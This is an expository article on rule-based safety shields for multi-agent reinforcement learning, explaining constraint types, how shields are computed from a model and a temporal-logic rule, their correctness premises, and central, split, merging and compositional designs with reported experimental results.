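# Symbolic safety guards for learned multi-agent policies: what they guarantee and where they fail

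## What does it mean to put a rule-based guard around agents that learn?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The method has produced strong game players and capable robots, but nothing in it stops the agent from doing something dangerous, either while it learns or afterwards. One remedy is to place a guard between the agent and its environment. The guard is a separate layer that blocks or corrects any action that would break an explicit safety rule.

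Guards are harder to build when several agents learn together, because the danger often comes from a combination of actions that would each be harmless alone. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two drivers who, unaware of each other, both decide to cross an unprotected junction.

### States, actions and the Markov game

At each time step, an agent observes the state, meaning everything about the present that affects what can happen next, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, usually a neural network whose weights change during training. Training aims to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount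 factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of n agents, a set of states that all of them observe, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. At every step, each agent i chooses an action a^i, and these choices form the joint action a = (a^1, …, a^n). The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ under that joint action, and agent i receives the reward R^i(s, a, s′). The agents' rewards may coincide, conflict, or do both in part. Since the next state depends on the joint action, no agent controls it alone. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten robots with five moves each have 5^10 joint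 actions, or nearly ten million.

Agents that learn at the same time pose another difficulty. Suppose robot A has learned that it can safely enter a narrow aisle because robot B always waits at the far end. B is learning too, and at some point its policy changes and it stops waiting. The aisle looks the same to A, but entering it now ends in a collision. A's environment has become non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state can have different results over time. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that this removes an assumption that the convergence proofs for single-agent learning rely on.

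In a small example from the same paper, a blue and an orange agent move left or right along a row of cells, or stay put. Each gains 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for colliding with the other. Subtracting reward for collisions is the obvious way to teach safety and may eventually make them rare, but it can't prevent them during learning, because the agents have to try unsafe actions to find out which ones are penalized.

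### What "safe" can demand

The word "safe" covers demands of very different strength. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven formal versions. For guards, the distinctions that matter are these:

- A hard constraint requires that the rule hold on every possible run. The survey's version asks that the agent keep the safety limit at every step with probability 1, which comes to the same thing when there are finitely many possible runs.
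- A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking the rule at any point during a run: P(some state on the run is unsafe) ≤ δ, where δ might be one in a thousand.
- A cost budget attaches a cost c_t ≥ 0 to each step and limits the average total: E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between an average budget and a hard limit. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage; going right ends the episode. Under a hard limit of five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every episode does five units of damage. Under an average budget of c units, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. With c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and the mean damage is five units, which meets the budget exactly. But one episode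 in six does no damage and about a third do more than five units, since (5/6)^6 ≈ 0.33, so the policy is unsafe if each episode must stay within five units.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any unsafe step, because the expected number is never smaller than that probability. If the expected number per run is at most 0.001 (without discounting), the chance of any violation is at most one in a thousand. But a low chance of violation doesn't guarantee a low expected number. If one run in a thousand goes wrong and then stays unsafe for a thousand steps, the average is one unsafe step per run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat the two limits as related but not equivalent in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

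A budget of zero is in theory a hard constraint, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. But a learning algorithm estimates the average from sampled episodes, and no finite sample can distinguish an average of zero from a very small one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, find a related problem with algorithms that simply count violations. Their estimates become unstable as the permitted violation probability shrinks, and small probabilities are the ones safety engineers would want to set.

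### Why constrained training gives no hard constraint

Most research on safe reinforcement learning builds safety into the training objective, which influences the policy but doesn't rule out any action. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) provides the best-known template. It adds cost functions and limits to the ordinary learning problem, then looks for the highest-reward policy whose expected discounted costs stay within those limits. The algorithm changes the policy in small steps so that it can use data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of the next one.

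Lagrangian methods, a simpler family, turn the limit into a price. Write J_R for expected reward, J_C for expected cost and d for the budget. Training then maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and after each round raises the price λ if the cost exceeded the budget, or lowers it (never below zero) if the cost fell short. The price rises only after the agent has overspent, so violations are part of how the method works. Tangri and Calliess note that Lagrangian methods offer no bound on violations during training. Constrained policy optimisation does bound the worst case at each update, but the bound leaves out the error in estimating costs from samples.

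Gu and colleagues extended both ideas to teams. In their constrained Markov game, each agent has its own costs and limits. Their algorithm MACPO updates the agents one after another, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the others. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead penalises costs using Lagrange multipliers. The paper promises "satisfaction of safety constraints at every iteration", but its theorem constrains only the expected discounted cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint at every iteration and still crash in some episodes. The theorem also applies to an idealised procedure that measures how far each policy has moved in every state, which is often intractable. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

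How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the task. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) trained three simulated agents to push a package around an obstacle without touching it, then tested each method from 500 starting positions for each of six training runs. Training on reward alone kept the package clear in 10.4% of episodes, MACPO in 9.1% and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 33.4%. But in a traffic task, MACPO spent no time above the congestion limit, and MAPPO-Lagrangian spent less than 1% of the time there that reward-only training did. Zheng and colleagues ran these baselines to show the advantages of their own method, so I would not rely on the exact gaps. Their method also works to a budget, and penalizes each agent according to its influence on the violation. It kept the rule in 82.0% of episodes with one obstacle but only 17.4% with three.

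Guarantees for constrained training are improving. Mestres and colleagues extend it to chance constraints and prove that, if the first policy is safe, the violation stays within a margin throughout training with high probability. The margin shrinks as the algorithm samples more runs per update and as its estimates become less biased, but the stated confidence falls with each update. They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, though they acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions do not hold for the version they used on the robots. Even a perfect version would leave a small probability of failure, which is acceptable for many purposes. Unlike all the methods discussed below, constrained training needs no model of the environment, which is a large advantage.

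### A network proposes, a symbolic part restricts

Neuro-symbolic AI is a broad label for systems that combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules that a person can read and a computer can reason about. In a guarded agent, a learned network proposes actions and an explicit symbolic part restricts them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that this split is practical because the argument for safety doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, which may be far too complicated to analyse.

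Every such guard depends on four parts, and the blue and orange agents from earlier are enough to show them.

The rule defines what must never happen. Designers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot with the rule "always, if the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it". For the two agents in the row of cells, the rule forbids sharing a cell and, when they are neighbours, swapping cells or moving into one another. Choosing the rule involves judgement. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), designers often settle for a weaker rule, in which an unavoidable crash caused by somebody else does not count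 as a violation.

The model describes what actions do. If two agents stand two cells apart and each steps towards the other, they land in the same cell. The rule mentions only the collision, so the guard needs the model to work out that these moves cause one. The model can be much coarser than the real environment, as long as it covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues state that hard guarantees are not available without such a model.

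The labelling function translates the raw state into the symbols used in the rule. In the grid, it turns two positions into one signed distance. For the office robot, it must determine whether the conference room is busy. If the input comes from a camera instead of a floor plan, this becomes a perception problem, and the label can be wrong.

The mechanism enforces a verdict of "unsafe" by making the agent do something else. For example, if blue stays where it is and orange tries to step into blue's cell, the guard that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe makes orange stay too and gives it a small penalty.

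A guard is sound if every action it permits is safe in the real system. It is permissive if it blocks few safe actions. These two goals conflict because, to stay sound, a guard must block any action it cannot show to be safe.

### Where the guard can act

A guard can act before the policy chooses. It gives the agent an action mask, which is a list of the actions allowed in the present state, and the policy picks from that list. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. A shield is a guard computed from a model and a formal rule, and it allows only actions after which the rule can still be kept. For example, if the rule is that a car must not go over a cliff, the shield has to make the car brake while it still has room to stop.

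The guard can also act after the policy has chosen an action, replacing that action if it is unsafe. This works even on a policy that has finished training without a guard. The substitute may be a random safe action or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. For continuous actions such as steering angles, it is often the safe action nearest to the policy's choice, and a guard that makes this substitution is called a safety filter. In a team, the guard must also determine which agents' actions to change. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues have the guard change as few agents' actions as possible, which determines how many agents are affected but not always which ones.

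The logic can also be a layer of the policy network. One such layer multiplies the network's preference for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to one. Gradients pass through this layer during training, so the safety rule shapes what the network learns, whereas a mask or a replacement is applied from outside the network.

A shield offers an unusually strong guarantee wherever it sits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove theirs correct whatever the learning algorithm does, provided that the model covers the real environment and the labels are right. If a violation occurs anyway, the model was wrong. The proof therefore holds even for a half-trained or malicious policy. But it relies on assumptions about the world, and the policy affects which of them get tested. Training steers a policy towards the states with the highest reward. If the model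 is slightly wrong about braking distances in one corner of the map, and the shortest route runs through that corner, training will send the agents there repeatedly. How well do guards proved correct for any policy hold up around policies trained to gain reward?

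## How does a shield rule out unsafe actions, and what does its guarantee assume?

The calculation behind a shield's guarantee treats safety as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an opponent, which decides everything about the environment that the model leaves open. An agent that can stay safe against the worst possible opponent can also stay safe in the real world, provided that the model allows for everything that might happen there.

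### From a rule to an action mask

As an example, a cart is rolling towards a parked cart. Its state is the gap between the two carts and its speed, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the cart accelerates by 1, holds its speed or brakes by 1, but it can't brake at speed 0 or accelerate at speed 2. The gap then shrinks by the new speed, and the cart crashes if the gap is 0 or less.

The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic as "always, the gap is greater than 0". A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the symbols for each step and enters an error state as soon as they show a violation. This rule needs only two automaton states, "no crash yet" and "error". Rules about sequences need more states because the automaton has to track part of the past. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank's valve must keep its setting for at least three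 seconds after each switch, so the automaton has to track how recently the valve switched. The translation works for any rule whose violations show up after finitely many steps. "The cart eventually reaches the depot" doesn't qualify, because a cart that hasn't arrived after an hour could still arrive later.

The program next combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of this product records the system's situation and the automaton's state. The product has to store anything from the past that the rule depends on. Position alone may not be enough, because a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but can't avoid a crash if it is moving fast. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows how much memory such rules need when the state records only position. The shield must remember the last two positions to enforce a limit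 on acceleration, and the last three to enforce a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The paper proves that no smaller memory is enough in general.

The program then starts with all the states that don't break the rule. It removes any state in which every action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed, and it repeats this until a full pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, from which suitable actions can prevent violations forever.

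For the cart, the first pass removes only the state (gap 1, speed 2), because even braking there leaves the cart at speed 1 and uses up the last unit of gap. The second pass removes nothing, because every remaining state still has an action that keeps the cart within the remaining states. For example, at (gap 2, speed 2) the cart can brake to (gap 1, speed 1) and then brake to a standstill. The calculation then stops, and the winning region contains every state with a positive gap except (gap 1, speed 2).

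The action mask for a state lists the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region:

| Gap | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | hold | brake | removed |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

At (gap 3, speed 1), accelerating would take the cart to speed 2 and a gap of 1. From there it would crash on the next step whatever it did, so the shield masks the action. The shield masks holding speed at (gap 3, speed 2) for the same reason. A guard that looked only one step ahead would allow both actions, because neither causes an immediate crash.

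In general, let T(s, a) be the set of states that the model allows after action a in state s, and let W_0 be the set of states that do not break the rule. Each pass computes

W_(k+1) = {s in W_k : for some action a, all of T(s, a) lies in W_k}

until nothing changes. The final set W is the winning region, and the mask at s contains every action a for which all of T(s, a) lies in W. According to Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

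Each of the cart's moves has only one outcome, so the opponent has nothing to decide. Suppose instead that the track is slippery and any attempt to brake might leave the speed unchanged. The first pass now also removes (gap 1, speed 1) and (gap 2, speed 2). The second pass removes (gap 2, speed 1), because a failed attempt to brake there leads to (gap 1, speed 1). Repeated passes remove every state in which the cart is moving, so the shield never lets the cart set off. The result is the same whether the brakes fail every other time or once in a million, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may be too conservative. A designer who knows that the brakes never fail twice in a row can add that to the model and get a usable shield again.

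The water tank example requires the same planning, but its rule involves time. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed keeps the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The product for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

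### The theorem and its premises

Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shields correct for one agent, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do so for several. In words, the theorem is that no run ever breaks the rule, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available, if the following premises hold:

- The model is correct, in that every change the real system can make also appears in it. Extra possibilities only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsound. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics in practice.
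- The labels are correct. At every step, the labelling function reports the symbols that really hold.
- The run starts inside the winning region. No shield can save a cart that starts at (gap 1, speed 2).
- Every action passes through the shield, and the system carries out the action that the shield lets through.
- The shield covers every agent. It either controls an agent's actions or treats that agent as part of the environment, with a model that includes everything the agent might do.

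The proof is by induction. The run starts in the winning region, where no state breaks the rule. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action, because the program removed any state without one. Every permitted action leads to another state in the region, whatever the environment does. The run therefore never leaves the region, so it never breaks the rule.

As long as the premises hold, the guarantee covers all policies, even malicious ones, because this argument doesn't depend on the policy. A cart rewarded for crashing and trained for a billion steps could still choose only "brake" or "hold" at (gap 3, speed 1). This is a much stronger claim than a test result, which covers only the policy tested and the situations that came up.

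The theorem covers only the rule as the designer wrote it, so a rule about parked carts does not protect a person standing on the track. It also does not cover what happens once the real system does something that the model excludes, and implementations handle this differently. The shield built by Alshiekh and colleagues only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their construction counts such an event as a win for the agent and permits every action from then on. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region.

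A shield that blocked every action except standing still could also satisfy a safety theorem, so Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield is permissive, meaning that it blocks no more than it must, given the model. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action would create a non-zero chance of a violation, and no later action could eliminate that chance. A coarse model can still make the shield block many actions that would have been harmless in reality, as happened with the slippery track.

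### What happened when agents trained behind shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The 9×9 grid contained walls and bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the 15×9 grid, the robot had to avoid an opponent that circled the centre. In the car test, the agent learned to drive around a block using the car's position and heading, while the shield used only information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away. In *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The grid and car shields each took at most two seconds to compute.

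The shielded agents broke none of these rules. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the grids, the car task and the water tank, because they spent no time on disastrous actions. In *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score.

The experiments found no violations, but they mainly tested the software for bugs, because the theorem already rules out violations when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions were true by construction, since the models of the grid worlds matched the simulations exactly, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the simulator's internal state instead of the screen. The finding about learning speed is more informative because no theorem implies it.

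Any single-agent learning algorithm that provably converges without a shield also provably converges with a fixed one, because the shield and its environment together form another ordinary environment. The learner may also need to see the shield's internal state, such as whether the valve last switched one second ago or ten. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues can't offer the same guarantee for teams, because there is no general convergence proof for multi-agent learning.

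If the shield replaces actions after the policy has chosen them, the designer must decide how to reward the original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the unsafe proposal or giving it the substitute action's reward. Penalties do not guarantee that the final policy makes no unsafe proposals, and the second option does not discourage them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The choice also affected performance. In the 15×9 grid, only one version found the best route. It submitted a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the highest-ranked safe one, and it received no penalty for unsafe proposals.

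### Allowing a little risk, and the software to do it

Where absolute safety would rule out nearly everything, a shield can use probabilities instead of a worst-case opponent. It assigns each action a risk,

risk(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · p(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most some threshold.

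That threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a threshold of 0.1. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The shield permits B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. But an agent that chooses B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A policy that gains reward from B will do this, so a shield with a positive threshold doesn't provide a hard constraint, or even a chance constraint at the stated level.

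Tolerating some risk can still improve performance. In a simulated delivery task by the same group, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone, and the shields assessed risk over the next 20 steps. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. These two drones learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded drone or the one allowed no risk.

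For years, using shields required expertise in formal methods, which few people who train policies have. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present tempestpy, a Python library that connects their shield-computing program, Tempest, to Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, and writes the labelling function. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then gives the learning algorithm an action mask at every step.

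Building the model is still the hard part. For one family of grid worlds, Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model directly from the environment's definition, so the two match by construction and the user needs no labelling function. The software can also treat other agents as adversaries. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. With the shield's threshold set to zero, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, whereas an unshielded agent was still running into the opponent at the end of training. The software lists every state of the model explicitly, which limits it to small problems. Generating models automatically for the common multi-agent environments is still future work.

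A shield is also easier to use when people can see why it blocked an action, and a table with millions of entries makes that hard. Finding the winning region is fast, but *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) notes that finding the most compact strategy that stays inside it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead generate decision trees that are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. The trees explain which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why it blocks the rest.

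### One shield for a whole team

A central shield applies the same construction to a team by treating the joint action as a single move. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build the product from a rule about all the agents and a coarse model of how joint actions change the symbols in that rule. At every step, the shield reads the joint state and joint action, and replaces the action if it would lead out of the winning region.

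They also propose factored shields, each of which covers part of the state space instead of a fixed set of agents. In the row of six cells from the earlier example, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, the orange agent must request a transfer from the second shield to the first. If the blue agent is staying in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move and orange has to stay in cell 4. Staying is safe only if no other agent has moved into cell 4 in the meantime, so each shield must work under the assumption that any agent requesting to leave might have to stay. The proof of correctness depends on this assumption. The shields also have to coordinate at every step, so factoring reduces the size of each calculation without making the agents independent.

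The experiments used four grid maps with two agents each, and two navigation tasks with four agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty step by step for unshielded agents that learned independently. These agents took longer routes but still collided on some maps, and on two maps they learned to stop trying to reach their targets. A better learning algorithm, which takes the other agent into account when the two might conflict, did well with a small penalty but still had occasional collisions. The table gives this algorithm's averages after 1,000 training episodes. No collisions occurred with either kind of shield.

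| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield improved the reward in three maps and lowered it very little in the fourth. Factored shields did somewhat worse, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they switch between shields. Lost time can't fully explain the result on the MIT map, where the reward fell by 36 points although factored shields added fewer than two steps on average and each step subtracts only one point.

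In the navigation tasks, four agents trained for 20,000 episodes with a different algorithm, based on deep neural networks. They never collided when they had factored shields, but without a shield they collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the second task, however, the shielded agents earned less reward than the unshielded ones. As in the single-agent experiments, the models described simulations that the researchers controlled.

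### The cost of adding agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on the grid maps, because the numbers of joint actions and joint states grow too quickly as agents are added. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions in every joint state, three have 125, and ten have nearly ten million, as in the earlier robot example. On a map with 50 open cells, two agents have 2,500 combinations of positions, which gives 62,500 pairs of a state and a joint action to check. Three agents have nearly 16 million such pairs, and ten have about 10^24.

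Better software only slightly raises the number of agents a shield can handle. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, far more than the 2021 experiments attempted. But on the 50-cell map, each additional agent multiplies the work by 250, so a thousandfold improvement allows only one more agent. Computing a shield takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and the graph is enormous. Coarser models help more. In the row of cells, for example, the shield needs only the distance between the two agents, not their exact positions.

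A complicated rule can also require a lot of computation. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes that, in the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, like 2^(2^n). But rules such as "never share a cell" are short, and for teams the number of agents is usually the bigger problem.

A shield doesn't need to predict how the agents will behave, because it permits only joint actions that are safe whatever the agents want. Predicting their behavior can be computationally hard. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) studies games between agents that have logical goals and learned, uncertain perceptions. Even in a one-round game, checking whether any agent could gain by changing its choice is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

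Factored shields limit computation as long as few agents gather in any one block, but they still depend on a coordinator that receives every agent's position and intended move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proposes giving each agent its own shield, computed only from what that agent can observe. This takes much less computation and needs no communication, but the agents generally lose the ability to coordinate.

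## Can each agent enforce its own share of the safety rule?

Separate shields reduce computation and communication, but each one controls only its own agent's action, while the team's safety depends on the agents' joint action.

### Why a safe set of joint actions may not split

Suppose two carts like the one in the previous section roll towards each other on the same track. Each has a top speed of 1, and at each step the gap between them shrinks by the sum of their new speeds. The gap is 2 and both carts are moving, so each can hold its speed or brake. If both hold, the gap falls to 0 and they crash. If one holds and the other brakes, the gap falls to 1, and the moving cart can still stop on the next step. If both brake, they stop with a gap of 2.

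A central shield blocks only "both hold" and allows the other three joint actions. Separate shields can't do this, because each one gives its own cart an action mask and the carts then choose simultaneously without communicating. If both masks contain "hold", both carts may hold. To prevent this, the right cart's shield can guarantee that its cart brakes, which leaves the left cart free to brake or hold. Alternatively, each shield can allow only the actions that are safe whatever the other cart does now, but then both carts have to brake.

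| Arrangement | Left cart may | Right cart may | Joint actions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central shield | hold or brake, but not both hold | hold or brake, but not both hold | 3 |
| Right cart promises to brake | hold, brake | brake | 2 |
| Neither cart relies on the other | brake | brake | 1 |

Separate masks M_1, …, M_n permit every combination in the product M_1 × … × M_n. For two agents, these combinations form a rectangle in the grid of joint actions. Separate masks can therefore reproduce a two-agent shield exactly only if its safe joint actions also form a rectangle. This condition fails, for example, when each agent has two actions and exactly three of the four joint actions are safe.

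The loss of permitted joint actions can grow with the team. If ten robots wait at a crossing that only one may enter at a time, a central shield permits 11 joint actions: all ten wait, or any one of them enters. With separate masks, only one robot's mask can include "enter", because two robots with that option could enter together and collide. This leaves two joint actions, and the robot allowed to enter may not be the one with the urgent delivery.

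If an agent's mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agents do, it can even be empty. Suppose the gap is 1, the left cart is moving and the right cart is parked. The left cart has to brake, but even braking ends in a crash if the right cart sets off at the same moment. The left cart's mask is therefore empty, although the pair "left brakes, right stays" is safe.

### Splitting a finished shield

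Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a central shield and split it before training begins. For each state of the shield and each label the agents might observe there, their algorithm builds the masks as follows:

1. It picks any joint action that the central shield permits and gives each agent a mask containing only its own part of that action.
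2. It takes another action of one agent and lists all the new joint actions that this would create, given the other agents' current masks.
3. It adds the action if the central shield permits every joint action on the list and every agent could still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every action of every agent.

For the two carts, the algorithm might start with "both brake". Adding "hold" to the left cart's mask allows one new joint action, which is safe. Adding "hold" to the right cart's mask as well would allow both carts to hold, so the algorithm rejects that addition. The left cart gets the right of way only because the algorithm tried it first.

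The condition about the shield's next state matters because a shield may have memory, which each agent must track on its own. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a water valve and see the flow through every valve, but not the other valves' settings. Water flows through an open valve only some of the time, so an agent that sees no flow through another valve can't tell whether that valve is closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether it is closed, the agents can no longer tell which masks apply.

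The split shields provably enforce everything that the central shield enforces, without communication between the agents. They also allow every joint action that the central shield allows if its safe joint actions always form rectangles and its next state is always clear from the labels. Otherwise, the algorithm may not find the most permissive masks, but it always leaves at least one joint action available.

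In grid worlds with two agents and 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions on average, and the split shields allowed 22.07. These averages cover all shield states, including those where the agents are far apart and nearly every joint action is safe. The difference is larger when the agents are close together, because the masks then let only one of them move into a contested area.

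The agents with split shields never broke the safety rule, and in the grid worlds neither kind of shield consistently led to higher returns. In another task, two agents with momentum had to swap places without colliding or drifting too far apart, while observing only their relative position. With random starting positions, the average return was 80.5 with split shields, 70.8 with a central shield and 33.2 with none, and the unshielded agents broke the rule about 116 times per 100 test episodes. Surprisingly, the split shields did better than the central one even though they are more restrictive. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest a reason for similar results in later tests. A central shield may allow or block an agent's action because of something the agent can't see,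 which makes the environment look erratic to the learner.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a central shield first, which limits it to small teams. Even for two agents in a grid, the synthesis program produced 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. Melcer and colleagues also report that several early versions of their hand-written models contained "subtle but serious bugs". In the later paper *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learned the shields without a model or a written rule, so there is no written rule against which to prove the shields correct.

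### Shields that merge when agents meet

Agents usually need to coordinate only with those nearby. The algorithm in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) therefore groups nearby agents at every time step and gives each group a central shield. This avoids splitting the rule between agents that are close together, where coordination matters most. Shields merge when groups meet and split when agents move apart. This removes the fixed borders where the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues make agents wait.

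The algorithm looks only k steps ahead so that it can compute shields while the agents are moving. It recomputes a shield when the shield expires or an agent is about to leave the shield's area.

In grid worlds with four agents, both the factored and the merging shields prevented all collisions, but agents with merging shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested teams of up to 12 agents in a continuous simulation, to which they added a braking action. When 12 agents had to spread out to different targets, agents with merging shields had no collisions, while agents trained with the same learning algorithm and a penalty for collisions averaged 38. The shielded agents also earned more reward.

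These shields need communication within each group, and if all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into one central shield, with all the computation that requires. The short lookahead also weakens the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues state that every action is safe, but they don't prove that each new shield starts from a state in which it can still prevent a violation. With k = 1, for example, a shield would let the cart from the previous section accelerate into a state where the next shield has no safe action to choose from. A k-step shield is sound only if no danger takes longer than k steps to unfold. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same criticism.

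The absence of collisions in the simulations also depended on knowing how the agents move. When the team had to learn this from experience and had no braking action, the safety rate per step stayed above 90%, well short of the 100% that a hard constraint requires.

### Promises in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling compute each agent's shield separately, without building a central one. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving a large system correct one component at a time. Each shield enforces a guarantee about its own agent's behavior, which other agents' shields may assume holds.

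Shields can fail to keep agents safe if their guarantees depend on each other. Suppose the left cart's shield guarantees that there will be no crash as long as the right cart avoids one, and the right cart's shield guarantees the same in reverse. Both guarantees may be valid, but the carts will still crash if each leaves the braking to the other. Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by ordering the agents and letting each shield rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order.

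Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and each of the nine others must keep the distance to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 metres. Each car can see only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Under these conditions, no shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind might run into it and bring both to a halt, leaving the middle car unable to control its distance to the car ahead.

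In a line of cars, the rear car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without assuming anything, that it won't hit the car ahead. The next car's shield assumes that guarantee and adds its own, and so on up the line. In general, the designer chooses guarantees φ_1, …, φ_n that together imply the team's rule. To compute agent i's shield, a program removes from the model all behaviour that would break φ_1, …, φ_(i−1), reduces the model to what agent i can observe, and searches for a shield that enforces φ_i. If the program finds a shield for every agent and the shields can run together, the team provably satisfies its rule without communicating.

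Giving each agent its own shield saves a great deal of computation. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance cut from 200 to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full rule, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

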